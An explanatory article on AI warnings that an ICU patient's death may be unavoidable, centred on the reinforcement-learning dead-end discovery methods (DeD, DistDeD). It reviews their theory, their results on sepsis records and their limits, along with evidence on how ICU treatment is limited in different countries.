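# AI Flags for Irreversible Patient Deterioration and Futile Treatment

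## What an irreversibility flag claims, and who decides to stop treatment

An irreversibility flag is a computer-generated warning that a patient's death may no longer be avoidable, or that a certain treatment is likely to make it so. Developers train the software on the records of earlier patients in intensive care units (ICUs), where staff use life-sustaining treatments, such as ventilators, dialysis and drugs that raise blood pressure, to replace or support failing vital functions. Much of the research concerns sepsis, in which the body's response to an infection damages its own organs. Doctors, families and courts disagreed about when to stop treatment long before this software existed, and their disagreement extends to the flags.

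Take an invented patient. She is 71 and has sepsis after a leak in her bowel. On her fourth day in the ICU a ventilator breathes for her, the nurses have doubled the dose of the drug that holds up her blood pressure, and her kidneys have begun to fail. She is sedated. She never wrote down what treatment she would want, so her son speaks for her. A warning appears on the monitor, and it could mean any of four things:

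- She is getting worse.
- She will probably die.
- She will die whatever anyone does.
- Further treatment is not worth giving.

A tired team could move from the first statement on that list to the last without noticing. But each statement needs different evidence, and evidence alone is not enough to support the last one.

A prediction that a patient is getting worse covers the next few hours, and tomorrow's blood tests will settle it. A prediction that she will probably die takes longer to check, and nobody can check it on her alone, because a risk of 80% is right if about 80 in every 100 patients with that figure die. Both predictions assume usual care, meaning that doctors treat her as they usually treat patients like her.

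Usual care includes stopping treatment for some patients. *Treatment Limitation and Risk-Adjusted Mortality Benchmarking in 190 Intensive Care Units*, an analysis of 136,236 US admissions, grouped patients by the limits doctors had set on their treatment within 24 hours. Among the 878 patients receiving only comfort care by then, 74.1% died, although a standard severity score had put their average risk of death at 39.6%. Those patients may well have been sicker than the score could detect, so the gap does not measure the effect of stopping treatment. But some deaths in any set of hospital records will reflect a decision to stop treatment as well as the patient's disease.

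Saying that a patient will die whatever anyone does is a much stronger claim than saying that most patients in her condition die. *Medical Dead-ends and Learning to Identify High-risk States and Treatments* (Fatemi, Killian and colleagues, 2021) defines the stronger claim exactly. In a dead-end state, death follows with probability one, whatever treatments come afterwards. In a rescue state, the right treatment at every step leads to recovery with certainty. Most patients are presumably in neither state. A count of deaths under usual care cannot establish a dead end, however many patients it includes, because it covers only the treatments that doctors actually gave. Suppose that 95 of every 100 patients in her condition die, and that surgeons rarely operate on such patients a second time. Even if the 95% figure is accurate, a second operation on the bowel might still save her.

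Saying that further treatment is not worth giving involves a value judgement. Two patients could face the same 10% chance of survival and the same likely disabilities, and one would accept treatment while the other refused it. Treatment may be worth giving even when death is certain. If a patient is sure to die by Thursday, two more days on the ventilator might give her daughter time to fly home, and some families would value that greatly. Doctors call a treatment futile when its chance of success is too low (quantitative futility) or when the life it could preserve would be no benefit to the patient (qualitative futility). Under either definition, someone has to judge what chance is too low or what quality of life is sufficient.

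### How intensive-care patients die

In richer countries, most deaths in intensive care now follow a decision to limit treatment. *Sex differences in limitations of life-sustaining treatment in the intensive care unit* (Hägglöf, Eriksson and colleagues, 2026) analysed 111,354 patients admitted to Swedish ICUs between January 2019 and August 2024. Of the 24,446 who died within 30 days, 17,479 (71.5%) had such a decision on record.

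The Swedish figure for treatment limits covers both withholding, where staff do not start or step up a treatment, and withdrawal, where they stop a treatment already running and expect the patient to die. In cases where doctors first set the limit inside the ICU, they ruled out resuscitation in 91.7% and withdrew a ventilator in only 12.4%. More than a third of the patients who had a limit were alive after 30 days.

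*End-of-life decision disparities according to the gross national income* (Martin-Loeches, Sprung and colleagues, 2025) uses older data from far more countries and counts withholding and withdrawal of treatment separately. It covers 10,547 patients who died in 199 ICUs in 36 countries in 2015 and 2016.

| How the patient died | All deaths (10,547) | Sepsis on admission (2,776) | High-income countries (9,017) | Lower-middle-income countries (157) |
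|---|---|---|---|---|
| After withdrawal | 38.8% | 36.2% | 42.6% | 10.8% |
| After withholding | 37.7% | 43.3% | 37.3% | 15.9% |
| After failed resuscitation | 16.8% | 19.3% | 13.1% | 70.7% |
| Brain death | 6.1% | 0.5% | 6.4% | 2.5% |
| After active shortening of dying | 0.5% | 0.7% | 0.6% | 0% |

The last column is based on only 157 deaths, but the contrast is too large to ignore. Doctors never set a limit on treatment for most ICU patients, but they had set one before most of the deaths in rich hospitals' records, and the software is trained on those deaths.

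### Who takes part in the decision

Who decides to stop treatment depends largely on where the patient is treated. In Sweden the treating doctor decides, after consulting at least one other licensed professional. Hägglöf and colleagues found a record of this consultation for 93.9% of the treatment limits first set in the ICU, of a conversation with the next of kin for 34.4%, and of one with the patient for 12.5%. Dutch law also lets the treating doctor withhold or withdraw treatment that the doctor considers futile. *Artificial intelligence and medical futility* (Prince, Wilkinson and colleagues, 2026) describes two other arrangements. In Texas a doctor may withdraw treatment as futile after consulting an ethics committee, a hospital panel that reviews disputed cases. In Canada doctors may not withdraw potentially life-sustaining treatment on their own authority, and the final decision rests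 with an independent board or with the surrogate, the person who decides for a patient unable to decide. The invented patient's son might therefore not hear about the decision in Sweden until the doctor had made it, while in Canada he could block it unless a board ruled against him.

*End-of-life decision-making in very old critically ill patients* (Sviri, Nagata and colleagues, 2026) cites a systematic review in which surrogates wrongly predicted the patient's wishes in a third of cases. When the outlook is unclear, Sviri and colleagues suggest a time-limited trial, in which the team continues treatment for an agreed period, with agreed signs of success or failure, and then reviews it. If doctors and family still disagree after long discussion, the usual steps are an internal review, a search for another hospital willing to take the patient, and an external review. A few disputes reach the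 courts. In France, several courts agreed with Vincent Lambert's doctor that continuing his treatment was unreasonable. Lambert died in 2019 after 11 years in a persistent vegetative state.

Even the official forms mix prediction with value judgments. *Timing matters* (Amacher, Gebert and colleagues, 2026) used the Swiss intensive-care registry to study 654,660 ICU stays. The registry has a category for treatment limits based on a doctor's finding of futility. It requires that the patient has deteriorated despite full intensive care, with no reasonable prospect of "meaningful benefit" or of a return to "an appropriate living environment". With a single tick, the doctor records both the clinical observation that the patient has deteriorated and a judgment about what counts as meaningful or appropriate.

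### Risk scores and false alarms

A risk score combines a patient's measurements into one number that rises with the danger. The SOFA score, for instance, gives points for failure in each of six organ systems. Researchers usually grade such scores by their AUC, which is the chance that the score ranks a random patient who died as riskier than a random one who lived. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect risk score gives 1.

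Helleberg, Sundelin and colleagues (2026), in *Predictive validity of daily sequential organ failure assessment (SOFA)-2 score*, tested SOFA-2, the newest version of the score, on 29,820 admissions to four Swedish ICUs. The first-day score had an AUC of 0.81 for death within 30 days. The AUC was 0.72 among patients with sepsis and 0.62 among the 3,635 admissions with the worst organ failure, 44.7% of which ended in death within 30 days. Part of that last drop occurs because patients selected for high scores differ less in their scores. But these are the patients for whom anyone would want an irreversibility flag, and the score predicted their deaths not much better than chance.

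AUC measures only how well a score ranks patients. A score can rank them well and still raise mostly false alarms, because the event it predicts is rare. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* (Patel, Crusco and colleagues, 2026) pooled tests of the prediction tools that Epic, a large supplier of electronic health records, sells to hospitals. Epic's deterioration index, which warns that a patient on an ordinary ward may soon die or need intensive care, had an AUC of 0.79 across 542,983 hospital stays. In one group of hospitals, the index caught half of the deteriorations at a low alarm threshold, but only 6% of its alarms were correct. At a higher threshold, 14% of alarms were correct, but the index missed three-quarters of the deteriorations.

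A nurse can dismiss a false alarm about deterioration after looking at the patient. An irreversibility flag is a false positive if the patient survives, or would have survived with continued treatment. The second kind of error is hard to identify because if doctors turn off a flagged patient's ventilator and she dies, her record will look like a correct prediction whether or not she could have lived.

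### Reinforcement learning, and learning it offline

A risk score either omits treatment choices or treats them as one more measurement. To support a claim about what will happen to a patient whatever anyone does, a system has to represent the choices themselves. Reinforcement learning, the branch of AI concerned with sequences of choices, does this.

The *state* is a summary of the patient at one moment, such as her blood pressure, oxygen level and laboratory results. An *action* is a treatment that the doctor could choose at that moment, say a dose of fluid. A *reward* is a number that the designer attaches to what happens next. A *policy* is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each state, and the habits of a hospital's doctors amount to one. The *value function* is the expected total future reward from a state, or from taking a given action in that state, if treatment then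 follows a given policy. Fatemi and colleagues write the total as

G = R₁ + γR₂ + γ²R₃ + …

where each R is the reward at one step and γ, between 0 and 1, sets how much later rewards count.

If the reward is −1 when a patient dies and 0 at every other step, and γ is 1, then the value of a state is minus the probability of death. This makes the difference between two of the four statements exact. "She will probably die" means that the value of her state is close to −1, perhaps −0.8, under the policy her doctors usually follow. "She will die whatever anyone does" means that the value is −1 under the best possible policy. A state with a value of −0.95 under usual care could have a best possible value of −0.95 or of −0.3.

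"Best" here means best among the actions in the model, so the calculation leaves out a second bowel operation if the model does not include one. This is a practical worry in sepsis. *Optimization of glucocorticoid administration in patients with sepsis using reinforcement learning* lists control of the source of infection among the things its data may not fully capture.

Software can learn a game by making bad moves and losing, but learning that way on ICU patients would endanger them. Medical researchers therefore mostly use offline reinforcement learning, which estimates the long-run value of actions from recorded decisions and outcomes alone. These records show what clinicians chose to do, but not what would have happened if they had chosen differently. *Artificial Intelligence to Facilitate SEP-1 Measure Compliance and Fluid Management in Sepsis* calls this a crucial challenge for the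 whole approach.

### What hospitals use in 2026

In 2024, 71% of US hospitals reported using predictive AI inside their electronic records, most commonly to predict inpatients' course or risks. The tools in routine use warn that a patient is getting worse or will probably die. Epic supplies a deterioration index, a sepsis model and an end-of-life care index. Patel and colleagues found a pooled AUC of 0.65 for the sepsis model. The end-of-life care index reached an AUC of 0.76 in outside tests, compared with 0.89 in Epic's own. *Early Warning Scores With and Without Artificial Intelligence* compared six scores over 362,926 patient encounters and found that one simple enough to calculate by hand beat two of the three AI tools.

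Flags for unavoidable death exist only in research. Fatemi and colleagues tested the best-known method, dead-end discovery (DeD), on past records of patients with sepsis. This is normal for the field. *The impact of temporal resampling on the safety of clinical reinforcement learning* (Frost, Vaidya and Harris, 2026) reviewed 50 studies of offline reinforcement learning in healthcare from the past decade. Three tested their models in a prospective human trial, two used a simulator, and the other 45 relied on historical data alone.

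Some research software also deals directly with whether treatment is worth continuing. In *Behaviour artificial intelligence technology to support the decision-making process*, Thoral, de Metz and colleagues (2026) asked 36 intensive-care doctors in Amsterdam to choose between continuing treatment, a one-week trial and withdrawal in each of 25 hypothetical cases. The researchers used the answers to build a system that estimates what share of those doctors would make each choice for a new patient. In their published example, the system estimated that 9% would continue treatment. It predicts doctors' opinions, which partly reflect their values, and does not estimate whether the patient could recover.

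People disagree about what these flags can do. Fatemi and colleagues hold that hospital records can be used to identify treatments that lead to unavoidable death, even when the records contain too little data to identify the best treatment. Prince and colleagues argue that better prediction, under suitable regulation, would make decisions about futility fairer and more consistent. Others see futility as a value judgement that prediction cannot settle, and say patients and families need a fair procedure for making it. Some critics warn that a flag learned from records can be self-fulfilling, because doctors stop treating the patients it marks and those deaths then count as evidence that it was right.

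## The view that records can show which treatments lead to unavoidable death

Most research that applies reinforcement learning to sepsis tries to find the best treatment for each patient. Fatemi and colleagues think hospital records cannot support that aim, so they use the records to identify dangerous treatments instead. This requires less information, because a doctor can judge a treatment dangerous from how similar patients fared after receiving it. Choosing the best treatment would require knowing how every available option turns out, including everything that might follow it. Suppose 40 patients in much the same condition received a large dose of fluid and 36 of them died. If the fluid caused the deaths, rather than some unrecorded difference between these patients and others, doctors have a reason to avoid that dose even though nobody knows what would have worked better.

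The search for a best treatment also tends to overrate treatments that doctors seldom gave. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) says the central danger of offline learning is that the value function has to estimate the consequences of actions that never appear in the data. Suppose doctors gave 24 treatments often, with about 70% of patients surviving each, and gave a 25th only twice, and both patients lived. Software that looks for the highest value will favour the 25th. *A Unified Benchmark for Dynamic Medical Treatment Reinforcement Learning* (2026) warns of this error, in which a fixed set of records yields falsely high values for rarely used treatments. Software trained on old records can't correct the error because it can't test the treatment on new patients.

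A common remedy is to keep the software's recommendations close to what doctors did. Fatemi and colleagues object that those doctors' decisions may have been poor. They also think sepsis suits their approach particularly well, because the treatment itself can make patients worse.

Other researchers still try to learn which treatments to recommend. *Deformed Q-learning for High-Dimensional Dynamic Treatment Regimes* (2026) uses patient records to learn which doses of fluid and vasopressors (drugs that raise blood pressure) to recommend. The records come from MIMIC-III, the public database of Boston intensive-care records that Fatemi and colleagues used. Patients whose early treatment agreed with the recommendations seemed to survive more often, but the paper describes this result as exploratory.

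### Warning before the last chance has gone

A wrong treatment can take a patient out of a rescue state, but once she enters a dead end, every state that follows is also a dead end until she dies, whatever treatment she gets. That may take hours or days, during which her doctors go on adjusting doses in the false hope that one of them will work. Taylor Killian, one of the method's developers, compared it to driving, telling MIT News that a driver is in a dead end as soon as they turn away from the other route, however far off the end of the road may be.

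So a warning is most useful just before the dead end. Microsoft's *Using reinforcement learning to identify high-risk states and treatments in healthcare*, the developers' account for general readers, calls this step the critical point, when there is still a chance to save the patient. The developers want a flag to bring a doctor to the bedside sooner and to rule out some of the doctor's options. They say that nobody should exclude patients from treatment because of a flag alone, and that even a red flag, the method's stricter warning, does not identify a dead end with mathematical precision.

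Under a rule called treatment security, if a treatment leads to a dead end or immediate death with probability λ or more, a policy should choose it with probability at most 1 − λ. For example, a treatment with an 80% chance of either outcome should go to no more than 20% of patients in the same state.

The rule comes from *Dead-ends and Secure Exploration in Reinforcement Learning* (2019), in which Fatemi, Sharma and colleagues tried to improve software that learns by trial and error. In some games, one wrong move makes defeat certain long before the game ends, and the software wastes many moves in between. It wastes even more when the reward is far away and many such dead ends lie along the route, a problem the researchers called the bridge effect. They added a second value function that limits how often the software tries each move, whatever exploration policy it follows, and tested it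 on problems including the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge*. The 2021 work applied this limit to records, where no exploration is possible.

### Two value functions

Records do not show when a patient entered a dead end, so researchers cannot count how often a treatment leads to one. Fatemi and colleagues estimate this probability indirectly, using two decision processes that have the same states, treatments and chances of moving from one state to another, but different rewards.

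- In the first process, the reward is −1 when a patient dies and 0 at every other step. Its value function is Q_D, which lies between −1 and 0.
- In the second, the reward is +1 when a patient recovers and 0 at every other step. Its value function is Q_R, which lies between 0 and 1.

Both value functions assume the best possible treatment at every later step and don't discount the future (γ = 1). The records cover up to 72 hours in four-hour steps, or 18 steps. With γ at 0.99, a death on the eighteenth step would count as only −0.84, and a patient certain to die would appear to have an 84% risk of death. *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Dead-Ends Avoidance and Recovery* (2023), which develops the idea for safe exploration, does use discounting, so it has to assume a maximum length for dead ends and set its threshold for them from that maximum.

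Without discounting, the value of giving a treatment in a certain state breaks down into three probabilities:

−Q_D = P_D + F_D + M_D

- P_D is the probability that the treatment takes the patient into a dead end.
- F_D is the probability that she dies at once, before she reaches another state.
- M_D is the probability that she reaches a state she could survive, and then dies anyway despite the best possible care.

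The sum is the lowest probability of death that anyone could achieve after giving this treatment. The developers call its complement, 1 + Q_D, the maximum hope of a good outcome, and they say a policy should choose the treatment with at most that probability.

For example, a treatment might lead to a dead end with probability 0.5, to immediate death with probability 0.1, and to a state in which a quarter of patients die even with the best care with probability 0.4. M_D is then 0.4 × 0.25 = 0.1, so −Q_D is 0.5 + 0.1 + 0.1 = 0.7, and the cap is 0.3. Treatment security alone would have allowed 0.4, because it counts only the dead ends and immediate deaths. If half the patients in that last state die under usual care, an accurate ordinary risk model would put the risk of death at 0.5 + 0.1 + 0.2 = 0.8. Better care could remove the 0.1 difference between that risk and −Q_D.

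Taken literally, the security rule can require doctors to give some patients the worse of two treatments. Suppose the safer one leads to a dead end with probability 0.2. The rule caps its use at 80%, so at least one patient in five must receive the other. A program exploring a game has reason to keep trying different moves, but a doctor who knows that one treatment is safer should give it every time. In a dead end the cap is zero for every treatment, so no policy can satisfy the rule. Fatemi and colleagues concede on their conference poster that not every policy can be made secure. In practice they use the values to raise warnings rather than to choose treatments at random, and the values make sense for that purpose whatever one thinks of the cap.

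Because estimates are never exact, the developers use the second value function to check the first, and they raise a flag only when both look bad. If the first were exact, the second would add nothing. When every stay ends in either death or recovery, the highest possible chance of recovery is one minus the lowest possible chance of death. In the example, Q_R is 0.4 × 0.75 = 0.3, the same as the cap.

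There is some evidence that a single score combining the chances of discharge and death can mislead. *Reinforcement Learning For Survival, A Clinically Motivated Method For Critically Ill Patients* (2022) examined such scores and found that they seemed to predict survival even for patients close to death. Using separate functions for discharge and death should make this error easier to notice, but it cannot reveal flaws in the records, because both functions are trained on the same patients.

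### What the theorem proves

Theorem 1, the mathematical core of the method, first establishes that a treatment has a Q_D of exactly −1 if and only if it is certain to lead to a dead end or to immediate death. Each stay earns a total of either −1 or 0, so the average can be −1 only if no path leads to recovery. A state is therefore a dead end exactly when every treatment available in it has a Q_D of −1.

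The theorem also shows that some threshold separates treatments that are certain to be fatal from all the others. When the list of states and treatments is fixed and finite, one of these other treatments must be the riskiest. If its lowest achievable risk of death is 0.97, any threshold between −1 and −0.97 separates the two groups. The proof does not give the threshold's value, and the developers note that the gap between the groups could be very small.

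The guarantee about the cap holds because M_D is a probability and cannot be negative, so −Q_D is at least as large as P_D + F_D. If P_D + F_D is at least λ, then 1 + Q_D is at most 1 − λ, and a policy that stays under the cap is secure. This is true for every λ, so nobody has to choose one.

Under a matching result for recovery, a policy that gives a treatment with probability at least Q_R will choose it often enough if it leads to rescue. Nobody could follow that literally either, because two treatments that were both certain to lead to rescue would each need a probability of one. The developers use the result only to confirm which treatments to avoid.

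All of this assumes exact values, but Fatemi and colleagues also prove a weaker result for estimates. The cap still works if the estimate equals −1 in every dead end, is never above zero, and is never higher than the estimates for the next step imply. They also calculate how much the cap loosens when the first condition isn't met. If the estimates in dead ends reach only −0.9, a treatment with an 80% chance of leading to a dead end gets a cap of 28% instead of 20%.

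The weaker result is the best support for the developers' claim that avoiding bad treatments is easier than finding good ones. A dead end leads only to another dead end or to death, whatever the doctor does. Software can therefore learn a dead end's value without working out every future that could follow from better choices, and errors about those futures do not invalidate the guarantee. The developers conclude that avoidance is an exponentially smaller problem than finding the best policy. Microsoft makes the stronger claim that the method "provably requires exponentially less data than the standard methods".

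The proof by Fatemi and colleagues does not fully support this view. Their argument assumes a table that stores a separate value for each state and treatment, with every entry starting at −1. Any treatment that nobody has tried therefore looks fatal, and they acknowledge that this would produce more false positives. They also warn that one of the proof's conditions may fail when a neural network replaces the table.

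The guarantee for estimates is also one-sided. A program that returned −1 for every treatment and every patient would meet all three conditions, because it would never rate a deadly treatment as safe, but it would label every patient as doomed. So the proof protects against underestimating a treatment's danger but not against wrongly judging that a patient cannot be saved. If the flag only calls a doctor to the bedside, that second error takes up some of the doctor's attention. It would do far more harm if anyone used the flag as a reason to stop treatment.

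### The Life-Gate test

The developers built a small computer game called Life-Gate to check the equations against known answers. The player can move up, down, left or right on a grid, or stay put. Grey walls block the way, and the game ends when the player reaches a blue square (a life gate) or a red square (a death gate). In most of the grid, each move has a 40% chance that the player drifts right instead of moving in the intended direction.

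A yellow area is the dead end. There, whatever the player chooses, the game moves it one square to the right with probability 0.7 and leaves it in place with probability 0.3, until it reaches a death gate. The player knows only its position, not the colours, so it can spend many turns choosing moves that make no difference, much as doctors might keep choosing treatments for a patient who can no longer recover.

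The software learned both value functions by playing. Apart from a few errors, the death value was −1 and the recovery value was 0 throughout the yellow area and nowhere else. Thresholds of −0.7 and 0.7 separated most dead-end squares from the rest, even though the developers stopped training before the values fully settled. The thresholds missed some squares in the top row of the yellow area, and the recovery value wrongly marked the top right corner of the grid. A threshold of −0.2 on the death value could give an earlier warning on squares where the player was in danger but could still escape.

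Life-Gate shows that the method can find dead ends from outcomes alone, without anyone labelling them. But it is an easier test than intensive care, because the player's position contains everything that affects what happens next, and the software could try any move in any square as often as it needed to.

### What changes with real patients

For patients, three neural networks replace the table. One condenses the history of 44 measurements and past treatments into a state, and it learns to do so by predicting the next set of measurements. The other two estimate Q_D and Q_R for each of 25 treatments. Each change made to adapt the method from the grid to hospital patients makes one of the theorem's assumptions harder to meet.

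The theorem applies only when the state contains everything relevant to the patient's future. Consider two patients with the same blood pressure, laboratory results and doses, one with an open leak in her bowel and one whose surgeon has closed it. If the network cannot distinguish them, it gives both the same value. If patients like the first are certain to die, patients like the second have a 40% risk, and the two kinds are equally common, that value would be about −0.7, which is wrong for both.

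The theorem also requires values for the best treatment in each state, and here the practical method departs furthest from the definition. A state is a dead end only if even its best treatment is hopeless. But the network has probably overrated the treatment with the highest of the 25 estimates, so Fatemi and colleagues use the median instead. This is statistically sensible, but it means that the method can flag a patient when 13 of the 25 treatments look bad, even if the other 12 would save her.

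The developers then set the thresholds by looking at patients' outcomes. A red flag requires a median Q_D of −0.25 or lower and a median Q_R of 0.75 or lower. The looser yellow flag uses −0.15 and 0.85. If the estimates were exact, a red flag would mean that at least half the available treatments left a risk of death of 25% or more, which is serious but far from certain death. The developers expect their networks to underestimate the risk, so the true risk behind a flag may well be higher. Measuring how much higher requires patient data, because it can't be derived from the theorem.

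Finally, the data must cover the treatments that matter. The 25 treatments are combinations of five levels of intravenous fluid and five levels of vasopressor. They do not include antibiotics, surgery or ventilator settings. "Whatever treatments come afterwards" therefore means any of these amounts of fluid and vasopressor, while all other care, including decisions to stop treatment, follows the Boston hospital's usual practice.

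The developers argue that records can show that a treatment should be avoided without showing which treatment is best. This holds when doctors have given the treatment often and the harm appears soon afterward. The argument is harder to defend for dead ends, because showing that a state is a dead end requires evidence that every treatment fails there. The same difficulty affects P_D, the first term of the equation, because estimating how often a treatment leads to a dead end requires knowing which states are dead ends. Such records are therefore better suited to warning about a particular dose than to judging that a patient cannot be saved.

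### DistDeD and the worst outcomes

Killian, Parbhoo and Ghassemi (2023) argue in *Risk Sensitive Dead-end Identification in Safety-Critical Offline Reinforcement Learning* that the original method is too optimistic because it reduces each treatment to its average result, which can hide a great deal of risk. Their version, DistDeD (distributional dead-end discovery), estimates the whole range of results and judges the treatment by the worst part of that range.

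For each treatment, the network produces 1,000 possible results between −1 and 0. The program averages the lowest share of them, α, so with α at 0.1 it averages the lowest 100. This average, called the conditional value at risk, is never higher than the ordinary mean and equals it when α is 1. A cap based on it is therefore at least as strict as the original cap, and treatment security still holds. The program does the same calculation for recovery and flags a state when the medians of both figures fall below their thresholds.

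The effect is stronger than the words "worst part" suggest. An actual stay earns either −1 or 0 and nothing in between, so one can work out what an exact version would report:

| Lowest achievable risk of death | Mean, as in DeD | Average of the worst tenth, as in DistDeD |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | −0.02 | −0.2 |
| 5% | −0.05 | −0.5 |
| 10% | −0.10 | −1 |
| 70% | −0.70 | −1 |

At a 10% risk of death, the worst tenth of outcomes are all deaths and the figure reaches −1. In the original method, −1 meant that death was certain, but here it could mean that nine patients in ten would live. A trained network gives a smoother, approximate range, so its figures will move less abruptly but in the same direction. The figure therefore no longer distinguishes a dead end from an ordinary serious illness, which matters little for an early warning but a lot for a claim that death is unavoidable.

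Killian and colleagues compared the two methods in Life-Gate, training both on a million random moves. They wrote three routes through the grid by hand and ran the two designed to go through the dead end 10,000 times with some randomness. DistDeD flagged the danger three steps earlier on average, usually while the player could still turn back.

Part of that lead may come from DistDeD raising the alarm at a lower risk of death. The alarm threshold was −0.15 for DeD and −0.5 for DistDeD, with α at 0.1. With exact values, DeD would raise the alarm at a 15% risk of death and DistDeD at 5%. Killian and colleagues chose both thresholds to limit false alarms, and they acknowledge that earlier warnings bring more of them. With exact values, both methods would also rank states in the same order of risk, apart from ties above 10%, so any improvement in how DistDeD ranks real patients must come from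 how its networks learn.

One change to the learning is to add a penalty to the network's error during training, which pushes the estimated values down. The designer chooses the penalty's weight, β. The penalty mainly lowers high values for treatments that rarely appear in the records, the kind of overestimate that would make software recommend the treatment given only twice. Treatments with little evidence behind them then look more dangerous, which lowers the figures further and makes flags appear earlier.

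This caution is reasonable when a doctor is choosing a treatment, because there should be evidence for a dose before it is used. But it works against the patient when the question is whether anything can still help her, because treatments that nobody has tried on similar patients count towards the conclusion that nothing will. *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Dead-Ends Avoidance and Recovery* describes the same kind of mistake in safe exploration, where an earlier method would label some safe states as dead ends because it was too conservative about states it had seldom visited.

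Estimating the worst outcomes is also harder than estimating a mean, because fewer patients provide the evidence. Yoo and Woo, in *Model Risk-sensitive Offline Reinforcement Learning*, warn that small errors in estimated returns can become large errors in estimated risk, and that learning from fixed data makes this worse. Killian and colleagues list as an advantage of DistDeD that a hospital could adjust α and the thresholds to suit its tolerance for false alarms, but no setting would correct a bad estimate. They also do not claim that the treatments DistDeD flags cause the deaths.

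### Successors and a dispute over rewards

*Safety-aware explainable deep reinforcement learning for nephrotoxic medication management in critical care* (2026) extends the approach to drugs that fight infection in sepsis but can damage the kidneys. Its system learns separate values for benefit and harm, predicts eight outcomes for each drug, including death, dialysis and septic shock, and advises against drugs whose estimated risk is too high. The AUC was 0.852 for death in intensive care and 0.923 for dialysis, so the system ranks patients well by risk. But the AUC cannot establish that a patient would have kept her kidneys on a different drug, which is what advice against a drug implies.

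*medR* (2026) criticizes rewards based only on survival or death. A strong patient may survive poor treatment and a very sick one may die despite excellent treatment, so software trained only on these outcomes can learn false links between treatments and survival. In the paper's tests on sepsis and ventilation, a policy trained on mortality alone had the lowest return of the methods compared. *medR* instead rewards immediate improvements in the patient's physiology.

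Dead-end discovery depends entirely on final outcomes, so the criticism also applies to it. Because a value function is an average, luck averages out with enough similar patients, but differences in how sick the patients were do not unless the state captures them. The developers could not easily adopt *medR*'s remedy, because adding rewards for better blood pressure would mean that −Q_D was no longer a probability of death and the theorem no longer applied.

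## What the dead-end method found in patients with sepsis

Fatemi and colleagues tested dead-end discovery on the MIMIC-III records of 19,611 adults with sepsis, of whom 1,881 died. The records cover up to 24 hours before the presumed start of sepsis and 48 hours after it. The researchers averaged each measurement within the four-hour steps and filled gaps from similar records. They trained their three networks on three-quarters of the patients and checked the training on another 5%. The results come from the remaining fifth, a test set of 2,660 survivors and 282 patients who died.

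Four-hour averages lose the order of events. If a patient's blood pressure fell at one o'clock and a nurse raised the vasopressor at two, the four-hour step contains an average pressure and a dose, but not which change came first. *The hidden risks of temporal resampling in clinical reinforcement learning* (2026) warns that the usual ways of evaluating a learned policy may not detect the damage, because they use the same processed data. The Boston test patients' records were also averaged this way, so their results cannot show how much damage the averaging did.

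### Red flags in the last two days

The paper's appendix gives the share of patients with a red flag on their state, judged by the median treatment, and the share whose doctors gave a treatment that crossed the same thresholds:

| Hours before the end of the record | State flagged, patients who died | State flagged, survivors | Treatment flagged, patients who died | Treatment flagged, survivors |
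|---|---|---|---|---|
| 48 | 2.7% | 0.2% | 2.7% | 0.7% |
| 24 | 10.6% | 0.1% | 12.2% | 0.6% |
| 12 | 14.7% | 0.2% | 12.8% | 0.4% |
| 8 | 17.8% | 0.2% | 13.4% | 0.6% |
| 4 | 22.0% | 0.3% | 20.1% | 0.5% |

The survivors' columns show the false positive rates, which are very low. The rates among patients who died rise steadily, so the flags are clearly related to whether patients survived. But the early figures are based on few people. Each percentage counts only patients whose records go back that far, and 2.7% of at most 282 patients is no more than seven.

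Most of the patients who died had no red flag even four hours before death. Another 17.6% had the looser yellow flag at that point, and about 60% had neither. The test cannot show whether most of these patients could still have been saved a few hours before they died or whether the method misses most dead ends.

Flags also tended to appear late. Of the patients who died, 89.3% had no flag in their first eight hours, from which Fatemi and colleagues infer that most could still have been saved when they arrived. A red flag lasted through the final eight hours for 13.9% of these patients and through the final 24 hours for 5%. Only 0.5% of survivors had a red flag that lasted more than eight hours.

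The paper's best-known claim, that 12% of the treatments given to terminally ill patients reduced their chances of survival, rests on a figure from the 24-hour row that does not show this. A red flag on a treatment means that its estimated value is low, not that another treatment would have been better. In a true dead end, all 25 treatments would have a flag, and none of them would have made any difference. In the last 12 hours, the treatments doctors gave crossed the thresholds less often than the median treatment did (13.4% against 17.8% at eight hours). By the software's estimates, then, some of these dying patients were receiving better treatment than the median option.

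### What happened around the first flag

To see whether treatment played a part, Fatemi and colleagues aligned patients' records by the time of their first flag, red or yellow. They included everyone in the test set with at least 24 hours of records before the flag and 16 hours after it: 77 survivors and 74 patients who died.

Before the flag, the patients who died and those who survived had similar estimated values and SOFA scores. The values began to fall four to eight hours before the flag, just as doctors sharply increased fluids and vasopressors. After the flag, the values recovered slightly in both groups, then collapsed in the patients who died and kept improving in the survivors. Fatemi and colleagues conclude that the two groups were not inherently different and that the choice of treatment may help push patients into dead ends.

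Some of the similarity comes from how the researchers chose the patients. All of them had gone a full day without a flag and then crossed the same thresholds, which limited how much their values could differ. The similar SOFA scores are better evidence, though they cannot rule out unrecorded differences, such as an untreated source of infection.

In *Machine-learning system flags remedies that might do more harm than good*, a news article from MIT's computer science department (EECS), Killian described the model as "almost eight hours ahead of a doctor's recognition of a patient's deterioration". The averages around the first flag are hard to reconcile with that claim, because doctors were already raising doses when the values turned, and the flag came hours later. The software also receives the latest dose as an input, so its estimate may fall partly because a worried doctor has just doubled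 the vasopressor.

The analysis also compares the treatment each patient received with the fifth-best of the 25 by estimated value. The treatments given scored clearly lower, among both survivors and patients who died, and Fatemi and colleagues infer that better options were available. But a gap of this kind would appear even if all 25 treatments were equally safe and the estimates differed only through random error, because the treatment given would still rank below the fifth-best in 20 cases out of 25. The researchers use the median for patients' states because they distrust the highest estimates, and they should be equally wary of the high estimates used in this comparison.

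### What counted as death

The software's data do not include the moment of death, so Fatemi and colleagues place it at the last entry in the record of a patient who died within 48 hours of that entry. They reason that death is imminent by then. They say the definition also covers cases in which staff disconnected life support or the patient asked for treatment to stop.

Stopping life support is not one of the 25 treatments. When a patient dies after her family asks to stop, the software learns only that death followed the doses of fluid and vasopressor she received in her last four hours. It cannot distinguish patients who died despite full treatment from those who died after doctors withdrew it.

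The paper describes three patients in detail, with extracts from their notes, and comfort-only care comes up in all three cases. The first patient had pneumonia, and the estimated value dropped suddenly about a day after the record began. A nurse's note from the same four-hour step mentions waiting for the patient's brother before a possible move to comfort care. The second patient died shortly after the family asked for comfort care. The third patient's last note records a plan to remove the breathing tube and give comfort care only. Fatemi and colleagues say the notes confirm that dead ends exist. The notes do show that staff expected these patients to die, but that expectation can also lead to a switch to comfort care that brings about the death.

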